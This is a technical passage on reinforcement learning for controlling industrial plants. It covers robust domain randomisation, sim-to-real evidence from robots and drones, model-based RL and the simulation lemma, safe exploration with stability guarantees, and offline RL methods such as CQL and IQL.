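A policy can have a high average return and still fail on a small group of plants. Suppose policy P earns a return of 100 on 99% of the simulated plants and 0 on the other 1%, while policy Q earns 95 on all of them. Ordinary domain randomisation maximises the average return, so it would select P, which averages 99, over Q. That may be sensible if a return of 0 means a high fuel bill, but not if it means a runaway reaction.

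EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains on the worst part of the distribution instead. It samples many simulators, runs the policy in each, and updates the policy using only the fraction $\alpha$ of runs with the lowest returns. In effect it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R \le q_\alpha\big]$$

where $R$ is the return of a run and $q_\alpha$ is the level that a fraction $\alpha$ of runs fall below. With $\alpha = 10\%$, policy P scores 90 in the example, because a tenth of its worst runs earn nothing, and Q wins with 95. The designer still has to supply a distribution, and now needs many more runs, since each update discards most of them. The batch also has to contain the failures. If a policy fails on 0.1% of plants, a batch of 100 draws misses them all about nine times in ten.

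In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set $\Xi$ of possible plants rather than a distribution over them, and the policy maximises its return on the worst plant in the set, $\max_\pi \min_{\xi\in\Xi} J_\xi(\pi)$. This gives the best guaranteed return across $\Xi$, but one implausible plant can determine the whole policy. The worst plant is also hard to find when the simulator is complex. Adversarial training approximates the search with a second agent, which learns to apply the disturbances that most reduce the first agent's return.

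### Policies that identify the plant as they run

A policy with memory can infer which plant it is controlling. If the cooling valve opens and the temperature falls less than usual, the exchanger may be fouled, and the policy can open the valve further next time. Designers provide the memory by using a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, or by adding recent readings and actions to the policy's input. Training still maximises the average return, but the policy can act differently on different plants.

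In rapid motor adaptation, a method for walking robots, an encoder compresses the simulator's true parameters into a short code for the policy. The true parameters are not available on the hardware, so a second network learns to estimate the code from recent readings and actions. This method suits a tightly controlled plant less well than a walking robot, because the plant's steady readings may not show the fouling until an upset has begun.

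Memory may not help in practice. Ferede and colleagues tried giving their drone policy up to three past actions or states as extra inputs, and even the true parameters. None of these clearly improved the simulated reward, so they left these inputs out. They suspect that longer training or different settings might change the result.

### What theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove bounds on how much return a randomised policy can lose. They compare it with the best possible policy for the real plant, where the earlier performance gap compared one policy in two environments. In the simplest case, the designer has $M$ simulators, draws each equally often, and one of them reproduces the real plant exactly. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than $H$ over $H$ steps. If the policy has memory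 and training finds the best average, the loss is at most

$$O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

where $O$ leaves out a constant and $D$ limits how many steps, on average, the controller needs to get from any state to any other. Apart from the logarithm, a run that is 100 times longer can lose ten times as much in total, which is a tenth as much per step. If every pair of simulators differs measurably in at least one situation, the loss grows even more slowly, with powers of $\log H$. The policy can then identify the plant and behave almost optimally afterwards. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can guarantee a loss below the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$ on every such set of simulators.

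The proof starts with a hypothetical policy that learns as it runs and loses at most $C$ in each simulator. The randomised policy has the best average return, so its average loss cannot exceed $C$ either. Its losses across all $M$ simulators therefore total at most $MC$, and in the worst case all of that loss occurs on the real plant. With infinitely many simulators, $M$ is replaced by one divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real plant, so the guarantee is weakest for unusual plants. If such a simulator is drawn once in a thousand episodes, this part of the bound is a thousand times $C$.

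The condition on $D$ is a serious limitation for dangerous equipment because it requires that the controller can always return the plant to normal operation, which bounds the loss from an early mistake. A controller cannot return a burst reactor to its setpoint. Chen and colleagues construct a case without the condition in which the loss grows in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate.

Sharper results exist for linear plants with quadratic costs, a standard test case in control theory. The plant follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, and the controller $u_t = Kx_t$ is chosen to keep the long-run average of the squared states and inputs small. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates $A$ and $B$ from $N$ experiments and compares three controller designs. The first treats the estimate as exact, the second minimises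 the average cost over a region of plausible values around it, and the third minimises the worst-case cost over that region.

With plenty of data, the excess costs of the randomised controller and the controller designed for the estimate both shrink in proportion to $1/N$, the best rate any method can achieve up to a constant factor. The worst-case design's excess cost also shrinks as $1/N$, but its bound is larger. With little data, designing for the estimate can be dangerous. In one example, the state grows by 5% a step without control but the estimated growth is only 1%, so the resulting controller is too weak to stabilise the real plant. In 500 simulated repeats on a three-state plant, the randomised and worst-case designs typically achieved stability with fewer experiments than the design based on the estimate. Fujinami and colleagues can explain this advantage theoretically for the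 worst-case design but not for randomisation.

The linear result depends on narrowing the sampling range as data accumulate. The bound on the excess cost contains a term proportional to the variance of the sampled parameters, so performance continues to suffer if the range stays wide after the estimate has improved. The result also benefits from an unusually strict objective, because the long-run cost is infinite on any plant that the controller fails to stabilise. Even a small share of unstable plants therefore rules a controller out. RL episodes end after a fixed time and their rewards are usually bounded, so high returns on other draws can outweigh a few unstable ones. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) builds on the linear theory to give an algorithm that preserves stability while reducing the average cost over the sampled plants at every iteration.

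For offline domain randomisation, Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the records grow, the fitted Gaussian converges on the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. This holds only if the records vary enough to identify those parameters. Otherwise the fit converges on the set of distributions that explain the records equally well.

In the example of reactors A and B, the records determine only $a - 5b$, so distributions concentrated on Model A, concentrated on Model B, or spread along the line between them all have the same likelihood. Only the last two would expose a policy to the dangerous reactor during training. An optimiser may return any of the three, so a narrow fitted range does not prove that the plant is well known. Engineers should check which combinations of parameters the records leave undetermined, and keep the range wide in those directions.

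All these guarantees assume that the real plant lies inside the randomised family, meaning that some setting of $\xi$ reproduces its behaviour. Both the simulator's equations and its parameter ranges must therefore fit the plant. Fickinger and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, the fit still converges to the distributions with the highest likelihood, but these no longer describe the true plant. Fujinami and colleagues do not resolve this case.

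### A delay that no draw contains

A one-variable plant is enough to show how the assumption can fail. Its deviation from the setpoint follows

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + b\,u(t)$$

and the policy is $u(t) = -x(t)$. Without control, any deviation grows by 20% a step. The engineers are unsure how strongly the actuator works, so they draw $b$ uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5. Substituting the policy gives $x(t+1) = (1.2 - b)\,x(t)$. The factor $1.2 - b$ lies between $-0.3$ and $0.7$, so the deviation dies away for every $b$ in the range. The policy would pass a million randomised tests as easily as ten.

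Now suppose that on the real plant each command takes effect one step late. The deviation then follows

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) - b\,x(t-1)$$

Substituting $x(t) = z^t$ gives $z^2 - 1.2z + b = 0$. For every $b$ in the range, the two roots are complex numbers of size $\sqrt{b}$, so the deviation oscillates with an amplitude that changes by a factor of $\sqrt{b}$ each step. The oscillations die away only if $b$ is below 1.

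| $b$ | Change per step, no delay | Size of swings per step, one-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.7 | × 0.71 |
| 0.9 | × 0.3 | × 0.95 |
| 1.2 | × 0 | × 1.10 |
| 1.5 | × −0.3 | × 1.22 |

The policy fails over half the range. The simulator gives its best result at $b = 1.2$, where it predicts that any deviation disappears in a single step, but on the delayed plant the same setting produces swings that grow by about 10% a step. No value of $b$ in the original simulator can reproduce the delay, so neither a wider range nor a worst-case search over $b$ would reliably find the fault.

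Randomising the delay would expose the fault quickly. If each test has an equal chance of no delay or a one-step delay, the policy fails in a quarter of the tests, and the chance that 20 tests all miss the fault is about 0.3%. Training can then search for a better policy. With $u(t) = -k\,x(t)$, any $k$ between 0.4 and about 0.67 is stable for every $b$ in the range, with or without the delay, but control is slower. At $b = 0.5$ without a delay, a controller with $k = 0.6$ takes about seven steps to halve a deviation, compared with two for the original.

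### Failure counts from physical robots

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to one target orientation after another. In ten physical trials, with cameras tracking markers on the hand and sensors tracking the block, the policy trained with every randomisation reached a median of 13 targets in a row, while a policy trained with none reached a median of zero. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) widened the randomisation ranges automatically. Its best policy was still unreliable, solving the cube in six of ten attempts from scrambles that took 15 face rotations to undo, but only two of ten from the hardest scrambles, which took 26.

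In a more recent comparison of ranges, Ferede and colleagues identified the parameters of a small racing drone with 3-inch propellers from flight data, then trained policies with every parameter fixed or varied by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. They trained another policy on much wider ranges that also covered a larger drone with 5-inch propellers. Each policy flew the small drone on three 12-second flights around a seven-gate track, with the battery almost empty by the last flight.

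| Training range | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in three real flights | Mean real speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 46 | 5, 5, 7 | 6.5 m/s |
| ±10% | 46 | 39, 39, 38 | 7.1 m/s |
| ±20% | 43 | 36, 35, 35 | 6.5 m/s |
| ±30% | 41 | 37, 37, 37 | 6.4 m/s |
| Ranges covering both drones | 42 | 31, 31, 31 | 6.4 m/s |

The failure in the first row was hardly detectable in simulation. In 1,000 simulated flights, the policy without randomisation crashed 0.6% of the time and the ±10% policy 0.3%. Policies also failed on a drone outside the family used in training. Even with ±30% variation, policies trained for one drone crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated flights on the other, because the two sets of ranges did not overlap.

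These flights show a large difference between some randomisation and none, but they do not establish how reliable the better policies are. Even if all nine flights with ±10% to ±30% variation counted as successes, the true failure rate could still be 28% at the 95% confidence level. There are also no reported repeats of the training runs, so some of the differences between ±10%, ±20% and ±30% may come from chance in training.

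*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports a similar contrast between simulation and hardware. In simulation, a policy trained without randomisation survived about as often as the randomised one, but on the physical robot such policies caused strong vibrations and immediate falls. The robot could still fall after successful transfer. Of the 79 trail runs for which the paper plots the distance to a fall, only two ended with the robot balanced at a standstill.

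### The cost of wide ranges

A policy that has to work on many plants may not be the best one for any of them. On the small drone, widening the randomisation from ±10% to ±30% reduced the mean real speed by about 10%, and the policy for both drones passed about 20% fewer gates than the ±10% policy. But the wider range made the simulator's forecasts more accurate. The real reward was about 18 points below the simulated 78 with ±10% variation, and 7 points below the simulated 60 with ±30%. A plant operator might accept slightly worse control for a more dependable forecast.

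Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared training over wide parameter ranges with measuring the parameters more accurately. A second simulated pendulum, whose mass and length were not given to the learner, stood in for the hardware. Policies trained on the initial guess scored −771 on average, where a score closer to zero is better. Policies trained over a wide range that included the true values scored −749, which was statistically no better. Estimating the mass and length from ten short test runs and training on that estimate raised the score to −344. Once any measurements were available, adding randomisation around the estimate made the results worse.

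The pendulum experiment suits measurement because its only unknowns were two numbers that simple tests can estimate. Rizvi and Tomar point out that they did not test effects missing from the simulator, such as friction or latency, where randomisation might help more. The widest ranges may also have needed more than the 75,000 training steps each policy received. Wider ranges did improve the score when the initial guess was further from the truth and no measurements were available.

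Evidence from physical robots also suggests that a moderate margin beyond the real range can help. *AffordSim* (2026) tested robot arms that learned from simulated demonstrations to put a banana on a plate. On the real table, the starting position varied within a 10 cm window. The best model succeeded in three of ten trials when trained with a 10 cm window, five of ten with 20 cm and four of ten with 30 cm. The number of demonstrations also rose with the window, from 300 to 2,700, so the width alone may not explain the gain, and the drop between 20 cm and 30 cm is a difference of one trial.

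On a plant, ranges that are too wide can leave no workable controller of the chosen type. Suppose the delay in the earlier example could be zero, one or two steps. With a two-step delay, stability requires $bk$ to lie between 0.2 and about 0.57. The weakest actuator, $b = 0.5$, then needs $k$ above 0.4, while the strongest, $b = 1.5$, needs $k$ below 0.38, so no amount of training can find a single gain that works for both. A controller with memory might cope by estimating $b$ as it runs, but the deviation would be growing in the meantime. If a short plant test narrows $b$ to between 0.8 and 1.2, any gain from about 0.26 to 0.47 works for all three delays.

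## Model-based reinforcement learning

In the last example, a short plant test narrowed one uncertain parameter and made a workable controller possible. Model-based RL takes much more from plant data, because it learns the whole dynamics model from them, usually as a neural network. The algorithm alternates between the plant and the model:

1. Record transitions on the plant, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The first batch comes from the existing controller or from deliberate tests.
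2. Fit a model $\hat p(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the recorded next states the highest probability.
3. Train a policy inside the model, or use the model to plan.
4. Run the result on the plant for a limited time and add the new transitions to the records.
5. Refit the model and repeat.

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture already mixed real and simulated experience in this way in 1990. Refitting matters because a new policy takes the plant to states that the old one rarely visited. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) measured how the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, and found that it grew more slowly with more training data.

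Model-based reinforcement learning needs less time on the plant because it reuses recorded plant data. Model-free algorithms adjust a policy or a Q-function directly from experience. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a dynamics model can evaluate any policy, whereas a Q-function is tied to one.

### Planning, short rollouts and latent models

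*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which uses model predictive control (MPC) with a learned model instead of a trained policy. At every step, PETS proposes many action sequences and simulates each from the current state several times, drawing the next states from an ensemble of five neural networks. It keeps the sequences with the highest average reward, proposes new ones close to them, and after a few rounds applies the first action of the best sequence. Because the dynamics model does not depend on the reward, an operator can change the objective without retraining. PETS must finish a search at every step, which is easier on a column that changes setpoints every five minutes than on a drone.

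Janner and colleagues' method, MBPO, trains a policy instead. It picks states at random from the plant records, runs the current policy from each for $k$ steps in the model, and uses these short runs, or rollouts, to update the policy and its Q-function. Dyna corresponds to $k = 1$. After training, choosing each action takes only one pass through the policy network.

A latent world model compresses the observations into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how it will change. PlaNet plans with such a model, while Dreamer trains a policy on imagined latent trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) describes how DayDreamer applied Dreamer's approach to physical robots for walking, manipulation and navigation. On a plant, a latent state with memory could stand in for quantities that no sensor measures, such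 as the heat between the thermometers of a storage tank. But the numbers in the latent state have no physical units, so engineers can't easily check them against an energy balance.

Recent robot research has extended these models to video. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robot policies by RL inside a learned video model and finds that alternately improving the model and the policy raises performance on the real robot. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Koopman eNMPC* (2025), by contrast, describes RL in process control as still in its infancy and largely model-free, and tests a model-based method on a simulated stirred-tank reactor.

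### Savings in real interaction

On the half-cheetah benchmark, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run, Chua and colleagues found that PETS needed an eighth as much data as soft actor-critic and a 125th as much as proximal policy optimisation. Both comparison methods are model-free, and proximal policy optimisation also discards its data after each update, which accounts for some of the larger factor. At the setpoint layer of a distillation column, the same reductions would shorten the 174 days needed for 50,000 steps to 22 days and less than two days respectively, but a simulated running task is poor evidence that they would carry over.

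Measured savings on physical robots are smaller. *WorldSample* (2026) combines real trials with trajectories from a world model, and reaches 95% success with 50% fewer real steps on an insertion task and 33% fewer on a sorting task. The other model-based methods in the comparison did much worse on insertion and assembly, where the quality of their generated trajectories limited them. Updating the world model with fresh data from the robot was critical. Model-free methods have also become more efficient. Smith and colleagues taught a four-legged robot to walk forward in 20 minutes on the hardware without a dynamics model.

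A much simpler model also greatly reduced the data needed. In *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce electric vehicles' energy use while respecting speed limits and arrival times. They specified the form of the equations, including air resistance that grows with the square of speed, and estimated only the unknown coefficients from data. An optimiser then planned the speed, and a feedback controller corrected for disturbances and model errors. The method saved more energy than two actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a Q-function together, and used at least 100 times fewer time steps. Much of that advantage probably comes from the physics supplied in advance, which suggests that a plant model should include good conservation equations where they exist and learn only what they leave out.

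Svedlund and colleagues also examined unmodelled dynamics, using a servo motor whose electrical time constant was not among the states supplied to the learner. They found model-free RL particularly sensitive to this kind of omission, and the controller had to be much less aggressive to remain stable. None of the savings above comes from a process plant.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Luo and colleagues credit to Kearns and Singh, bounds the error in a policy's predicted value when the model is slightly wrong at every step. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R$, that the model has the right reward function, and that the total variation distance between $\hat p$ and the true $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

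Let $V(s)$ be the expected return of a fixed policy from state $s$ on the plant, and $\hat V(s)$ its expected return in the model. Each equals the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the system goes next:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[V(s')], \qquad \hat V(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[\hat V(s')]$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the reward. Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V(s')]$ then splits the difference into two parts:

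$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{p}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big]$$

The first bracket compares the same values under two distributions. No value can exceed $R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = R/(1-\gamma)$, and at most $\varepsilon$ of the probability is in the wrong place, so the bracket is at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. The final term is an average of later errors, which cannot exceed the largest error anywhere, $\Delta$. Therefore

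$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon R}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a wrongly predicted state affects all later rewards, and the other because the model can make such an error at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, together they multiply $\varepsilon$ by almost 10,000. The largest possible value is $100R$, so a per-step error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ can shift the predicted value by nearly a tenth of that maximum.

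Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the derivation overcounts error. It adds $\varepsilon$ at every step, even for probability that the model has already misplaced. They instead track the overlap between the two distributions, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps, and obtain the smallest possible bound.

| Error per step, $\varepsilon$ | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
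|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $0.99R$ | $0.98R$ |
| 0.001 | $9.9R$ | $9.0R$ |
| 0.01 | $99R$ | $50R$ |
| 0.1 | $990R$ (more than is possible) | $91R$ |

In a plant version of their worst case, the model predicts that normal operation will continue indefinitely, but the real plant has a probability $\varepsilon$ of shutting down permanently at each step. With five-minute steps, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ means a shutdown after three and a half days on average, and the model overestimates the value by $9R$. A shutdown once in ten years corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about one in a million, so a model could omit it entirely and still pass almost any accuracy test.

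The lemma compares one policy in two environments. A policy optimised in the model can lose twice as much relative to the best policy for the plant, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one. Lobel and Parr also show this doubling.

Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for every state and action. Luo and colleagues give a version of the bound that uses the average error on the recorded data, plus a term for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that term exceeds $100R$ if the policy shifts its average valve command by more than about 0.5% of the command's random spread. The bound therefore shows how errors scale but is too loose to certify any useful change of policy.

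Total variation is also a poor measure of model error for some plants. If a noiseless reactor reaches 80.1 °C and the model predicts exactly 80.0 °C, the distance is 1, its maximum, although the error is harmless. The alternative is to measure errors in degrees and calculate how fast the plant magnifies them. If a model is wrong by up to 0.1 °C a minute, the accumulated error depends on the reactor. Without control, differences in reactor A from the earlier example shrink by 10% a minute, so the accumulated error never exceeds 1 °C. In reactor B they grow by 10% a minute, and the possible error is 1.6 °C after ten minutes and about 300 °C after an hour.

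### How long to trust the model

Short rollouts limit this accumulation. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ measure how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and let $\varepsilon_m$ be the model's one-step error under the current policy. After some rearrangement, Janner and colleagues' bound says that the return on the plant can fall short of the return estimated from $k$-step rollouts by at most

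$$\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\varepsilon_m\right]$$

The part due to old data shrinks as rollouts get longer, while the part due to the model grows in proportion to $k$. Adding a step reduces the total as long as $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$ is larger than $\varepsilon_m$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is half the policy shift, 11 steps if it is nine-tenths, and zero if the two are equal. Under a more cautious version of the bound, which assumes that the model gets worse quickly as the policy changes, the best length is always zero. Janner and colleagues justify using the model with measurements showing that it degrades more slowly than this.

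Luo and colleagues describe rollouts of fewer than ten steps as typical. On a column with five-minute steps, such a rollout covers less than 50 minutes, while an upset can take hours to settle. The Q-function has to account for everything after the rollout ends, and it learns about slow effects mainly from the plant records. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that if rollouts are too short, the policy optimises the immediate reward and neglects the future. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed rollout length with one that depends on an estimate of where the model is reliable.

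### Model exploitation

These bounds assume no particular pattern in the model's errors, but an optimiser favours errors that raise its predicted reward, as it does in a faulty simulator. With a learned model, this is called model exploitation.

Suppose 100 combinations of setpoints all cost the same on the real plant, and the model's estimate of each hourly cost has an independent error with a standard deviation of €10. The combination with the lowest estimate will appear to save about €25 an hour on average, but the actual saving is zero. Searching more combinations makes the false saving larger, and with 1,000 it rises to about €32 an hour.

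Model errors are also largest where there are no data to correct them. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran MBPO on variants of the half-cheetah, using one simulation in place of the real system. The learned model predicted well near its training data, but outside that data its error exceeded that of an untrained, random model.

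Another experiment supplemented fixed records of the "real" cheetah with unlimited practice in a second simulator that had the wrong gravity. The extra practice helped only when the simulator was nearly right. Records alone gave a return of 8,376. Adding a simulator with gravity 5% too high raised the return to 10,967, but gravity 50% too high lowered it to 7,027, and doubled gravity lowered it to 5,228.

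### Ensembles, penalties and shared mistakes

The usual defence is to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Chua and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the plant or its sensors, and a network can represent it by predicting a spread as well as a mean. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. A single network's predicted spread does not measure it, and Chua and colleagues warn that this spread can take arbitrary values far from the data. They therefore train several networks, each on a random resample of the data. The networks should agree where data are plentiful but may disagree where data are scarce.

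An algorithm can penalise this disagreement or seek it out. An uncertainty penalty trains the policy on $r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$, where $u$ is the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to avoid it. Offline RL applies the same idea to fixed records. PEARL, an emission-reducing controller in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), builds on PETS but starts by seeking out the states with the greatest predictive variance, because data from those states improve the model most. On a hazardous plant, operators may have spent years avoiding those states.

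Both uses depend on the ensemble's members disagreeing wherever they are wrong. But the members share the same records, inputs and usually network design, so they can also make the same mistake. As an extreme case, suppose engineers model reactor B by fitting five models of the form $x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + c\,v_t$ to resampled records from normal operation, where $x_t$ is the deviation in degrees and $v_t$ is the extra opening of the cooling valve. As before, because the controller follows a fixed rule, the records determine only $a + 5c$, which is 0.5. Model-fitting methods commonly favour small coefficients by default, and the smallest pair that fits is about $a = 0.02$ and $c = 0.10$.

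All five models settle near that pair and agree closely. The true value of $c$ is $-0.12$, but every model predicts that opening the cooling valve heats the reactor.

If the reactor were 1 °C too hot, a policy trained in these models would close the valve by 0.2 points, and the models would predict zero deviation a minute later. On the real reactor, the deviation would grow by about 12% a minute. An uncertainty penalty would not prevent this, because the models almost completely agree. Starting each model from large random coefficients could make them disagree, but the amount would then depend on how the engineers chose those coefficients and not on the plant. Data from the new policy would correct the model at the next refit, provided an operator or fallback controller stepped in first. If the deviation started at 0.3 °C, they would have about half an hour before it passed 12 °C, beyond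 which full cooling cannot bring it back.

### Exploring inside a certified region

The loop must therefore collect informative data without entering states from which the plant cannot recover. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state. The standard deviation grows with distance from the data.

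Their method starts with a controller that is already safe in a small region and a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is lowest at the setpoint. If this quantity falls at every step, the plant returns to the setpoint. The algorithm checks a fine grid of states and certifies the largest region in which the quantity falls even for the worst next state within the model's error bars. Among the actions sure to keep the plant inside that region, it then tries the one with the most uncertain outcome, refits the model and repeats the check. As the data improve, the error bars shrink and the region can grow. In simulation, the method improved a neural network policy for balancing a pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

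Reactor B, with its original controller, is an example of how the region grows. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example ignores random disturbances and replaces the Gaussian process with the assumption that two deviations 1 °C apart will be at most 1.3 °C apart a minute later. In normal operation, the engineers see a deviation of 0.35 °C fall to 0.175 °C in a minute. A deviation of $y$ can then become at most $0.175 + 1.3(y - 0.35)$, which is below $y$ for any $y$ up to 0.93 °C. The engineers can safely test the reactor just below that point, and each new measurement extends the region, first to 2.5 °C, then to 5.7 °C, 7.8 °C and 9.2 °C. The steps get smaller as cooling reaches its limit, and the region never passes the true boundary at 12 °C.

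The result depends entirely on the assumed 1.3. In the real reactor, the separation grows to at most 1.1 °C. Had the engineers assumed 1.05, the second extension would have certified deviations of up to 20 °C, and a test at that deviation would have caused a runaway. Berkenkamp and colleagues' guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, but it also assumes a known limit on how sharply the dynamics can change and a Gaussian process whose smoothness suits the plant. Engineers cannot use records of normal operation to confirm either assumption in regions the plant has never visited. A relief valve that opens suddenly or a pump that trips violates both assumptions, and Chua and colleagues also consider common Gaussian-process models unsuited to abrupt changes.

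The method is impractical for large plants. An exact Gaussian process compares every record with every other, so a year of five-minute readings produces a table of 11 billion entries, and doubling the records multiplies the fitting time by eight. The grid is a harder obstacle, because the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 checks, and the 82 variables of Column A would need $10^{164}$. The method also needs measurements or good estimates of the whole state.

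The process-systems survey by Bloor and colleagues describes work in which Mowbray and colleagues used the same error bars, from a Gaussian process, to set a safety margin inside each operating limit. The margins widen where the model is less certain, and the designers tune them so that the policy respects the limits with a chosen probability. This avoids searching a grid of states, but it does not guarantee that the plant can recover when a limit is broken.

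## Offline reinforcement learning from operating records

Model-based RL collects new data from the plant whenever its policy changes, whereas offline RL trains only on existing records, usually from when operators or PID loops ran the plant. Many plants already have years of such records, and the policy does not control any equipment until training has ended.

### Why ordinary value learning fails

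Most value-based algorithms fit a network $Q$ so that every recorded step satisfies

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The left side concerns an action in the records. The right side searches over every possible next action $a'$, including ones that nobody has taken in that state, for which the network's output is a guess. Some guesses are too high, and the maximum picks those out. On a live plant, the controller would try the action, receive a poor reward and lower its estimate. Offline, the error stays, and it also enters the target for the step before. If guessing adds $\delta$ to the maximum at every step, the estimated values end up too high by $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as extrapolation error.

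Suppose operators can open a boiler's air damper further when the boiler is in a certain state. The figures below are invented and include only the immediate value of each action.

| Extra opening | Share of records | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70% | 10 |
| 5 points | 25% | 11 |
| 15 points | 5% | 14 |
| 40 points | none | 20 |

The last value is pure extrapolation. On the real boiler, that much air would put out the flame and trip the unit, but ordinary value learning would choose it.

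### Keeping the policy near the data

The simplest remedy is to reward the policy for imitating the operators. Fujimoto and Gu start from TD3, an algorithm that trains a policy together with two Q-functions and uses the lower of their two estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this precaution with reducing overestimation, but it is not enough offline. Their version, TD3+BC, adds one term for behaviour cloning, which means copying recorded actions:

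$$\pi = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of records. In the table, the estimated value rises by about 0.25 per point of opening, and the operators' average opening is 2 points, so the best compromise is $2 + \lambda/8$ points. The policy opens the damper by 7 points when $\lambda = 40$, which is within the range that operators have used, and by nearly 40 points when $\lambda = 300$. The squared term also pulls the policy towards the average action, which operators may never have tried. For example, if half the operators add nothing and half add 30 points, the average is 15 points, which none of them chose.

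Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the values instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fit $Q$ by minimising

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where $y$ is the usual target and $\mu$ is the distribution of actions that the current policy takes. The first term lowers the value of the policy's actions and raises the value of the operators'. If $Q$ is a simple table, the solution is

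$$Q = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the action's share of the records. Take $\alpha = 0.2$ and a policy that opens the damper by 15 points 80% of the time and by 0 or 5 points 10% of the time each. The value of the 15-point opening falls from 14 to 11.0, while that of the 5-point opening rises to 11.1 and becomes the highest. For the 40-point opening $\beta$ is zero, so the penalty is unlimited as soon as the policy gives that action any weight.

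Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's average value under this $Q$ is no higher than its true value. The $\alpha$ required depends on how noisy the plant is, and $Q$ can still overestimate single actions, especially common ones. The bound is on expected return, so it does not rule out a policy that usually performs well but occasionally trips the boiler.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) avoids untried actions altogether. Its algorithm, IQL, fits a value $V(s)$ to the Q-values of recorded actions only, by minimising

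$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when $Q$ is below $V$ and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$ the errors have equal weight and $V$ is the average of the recorded values, 10.45 in the table. A higher $\tau$ gives more weight to the good actions, so $V$ rises to 10.75 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 13.4 at $\tau = 0.99$, approaching the best recorded value of 14. IQL then uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the target for $Q$, without taking a maximum over actions.

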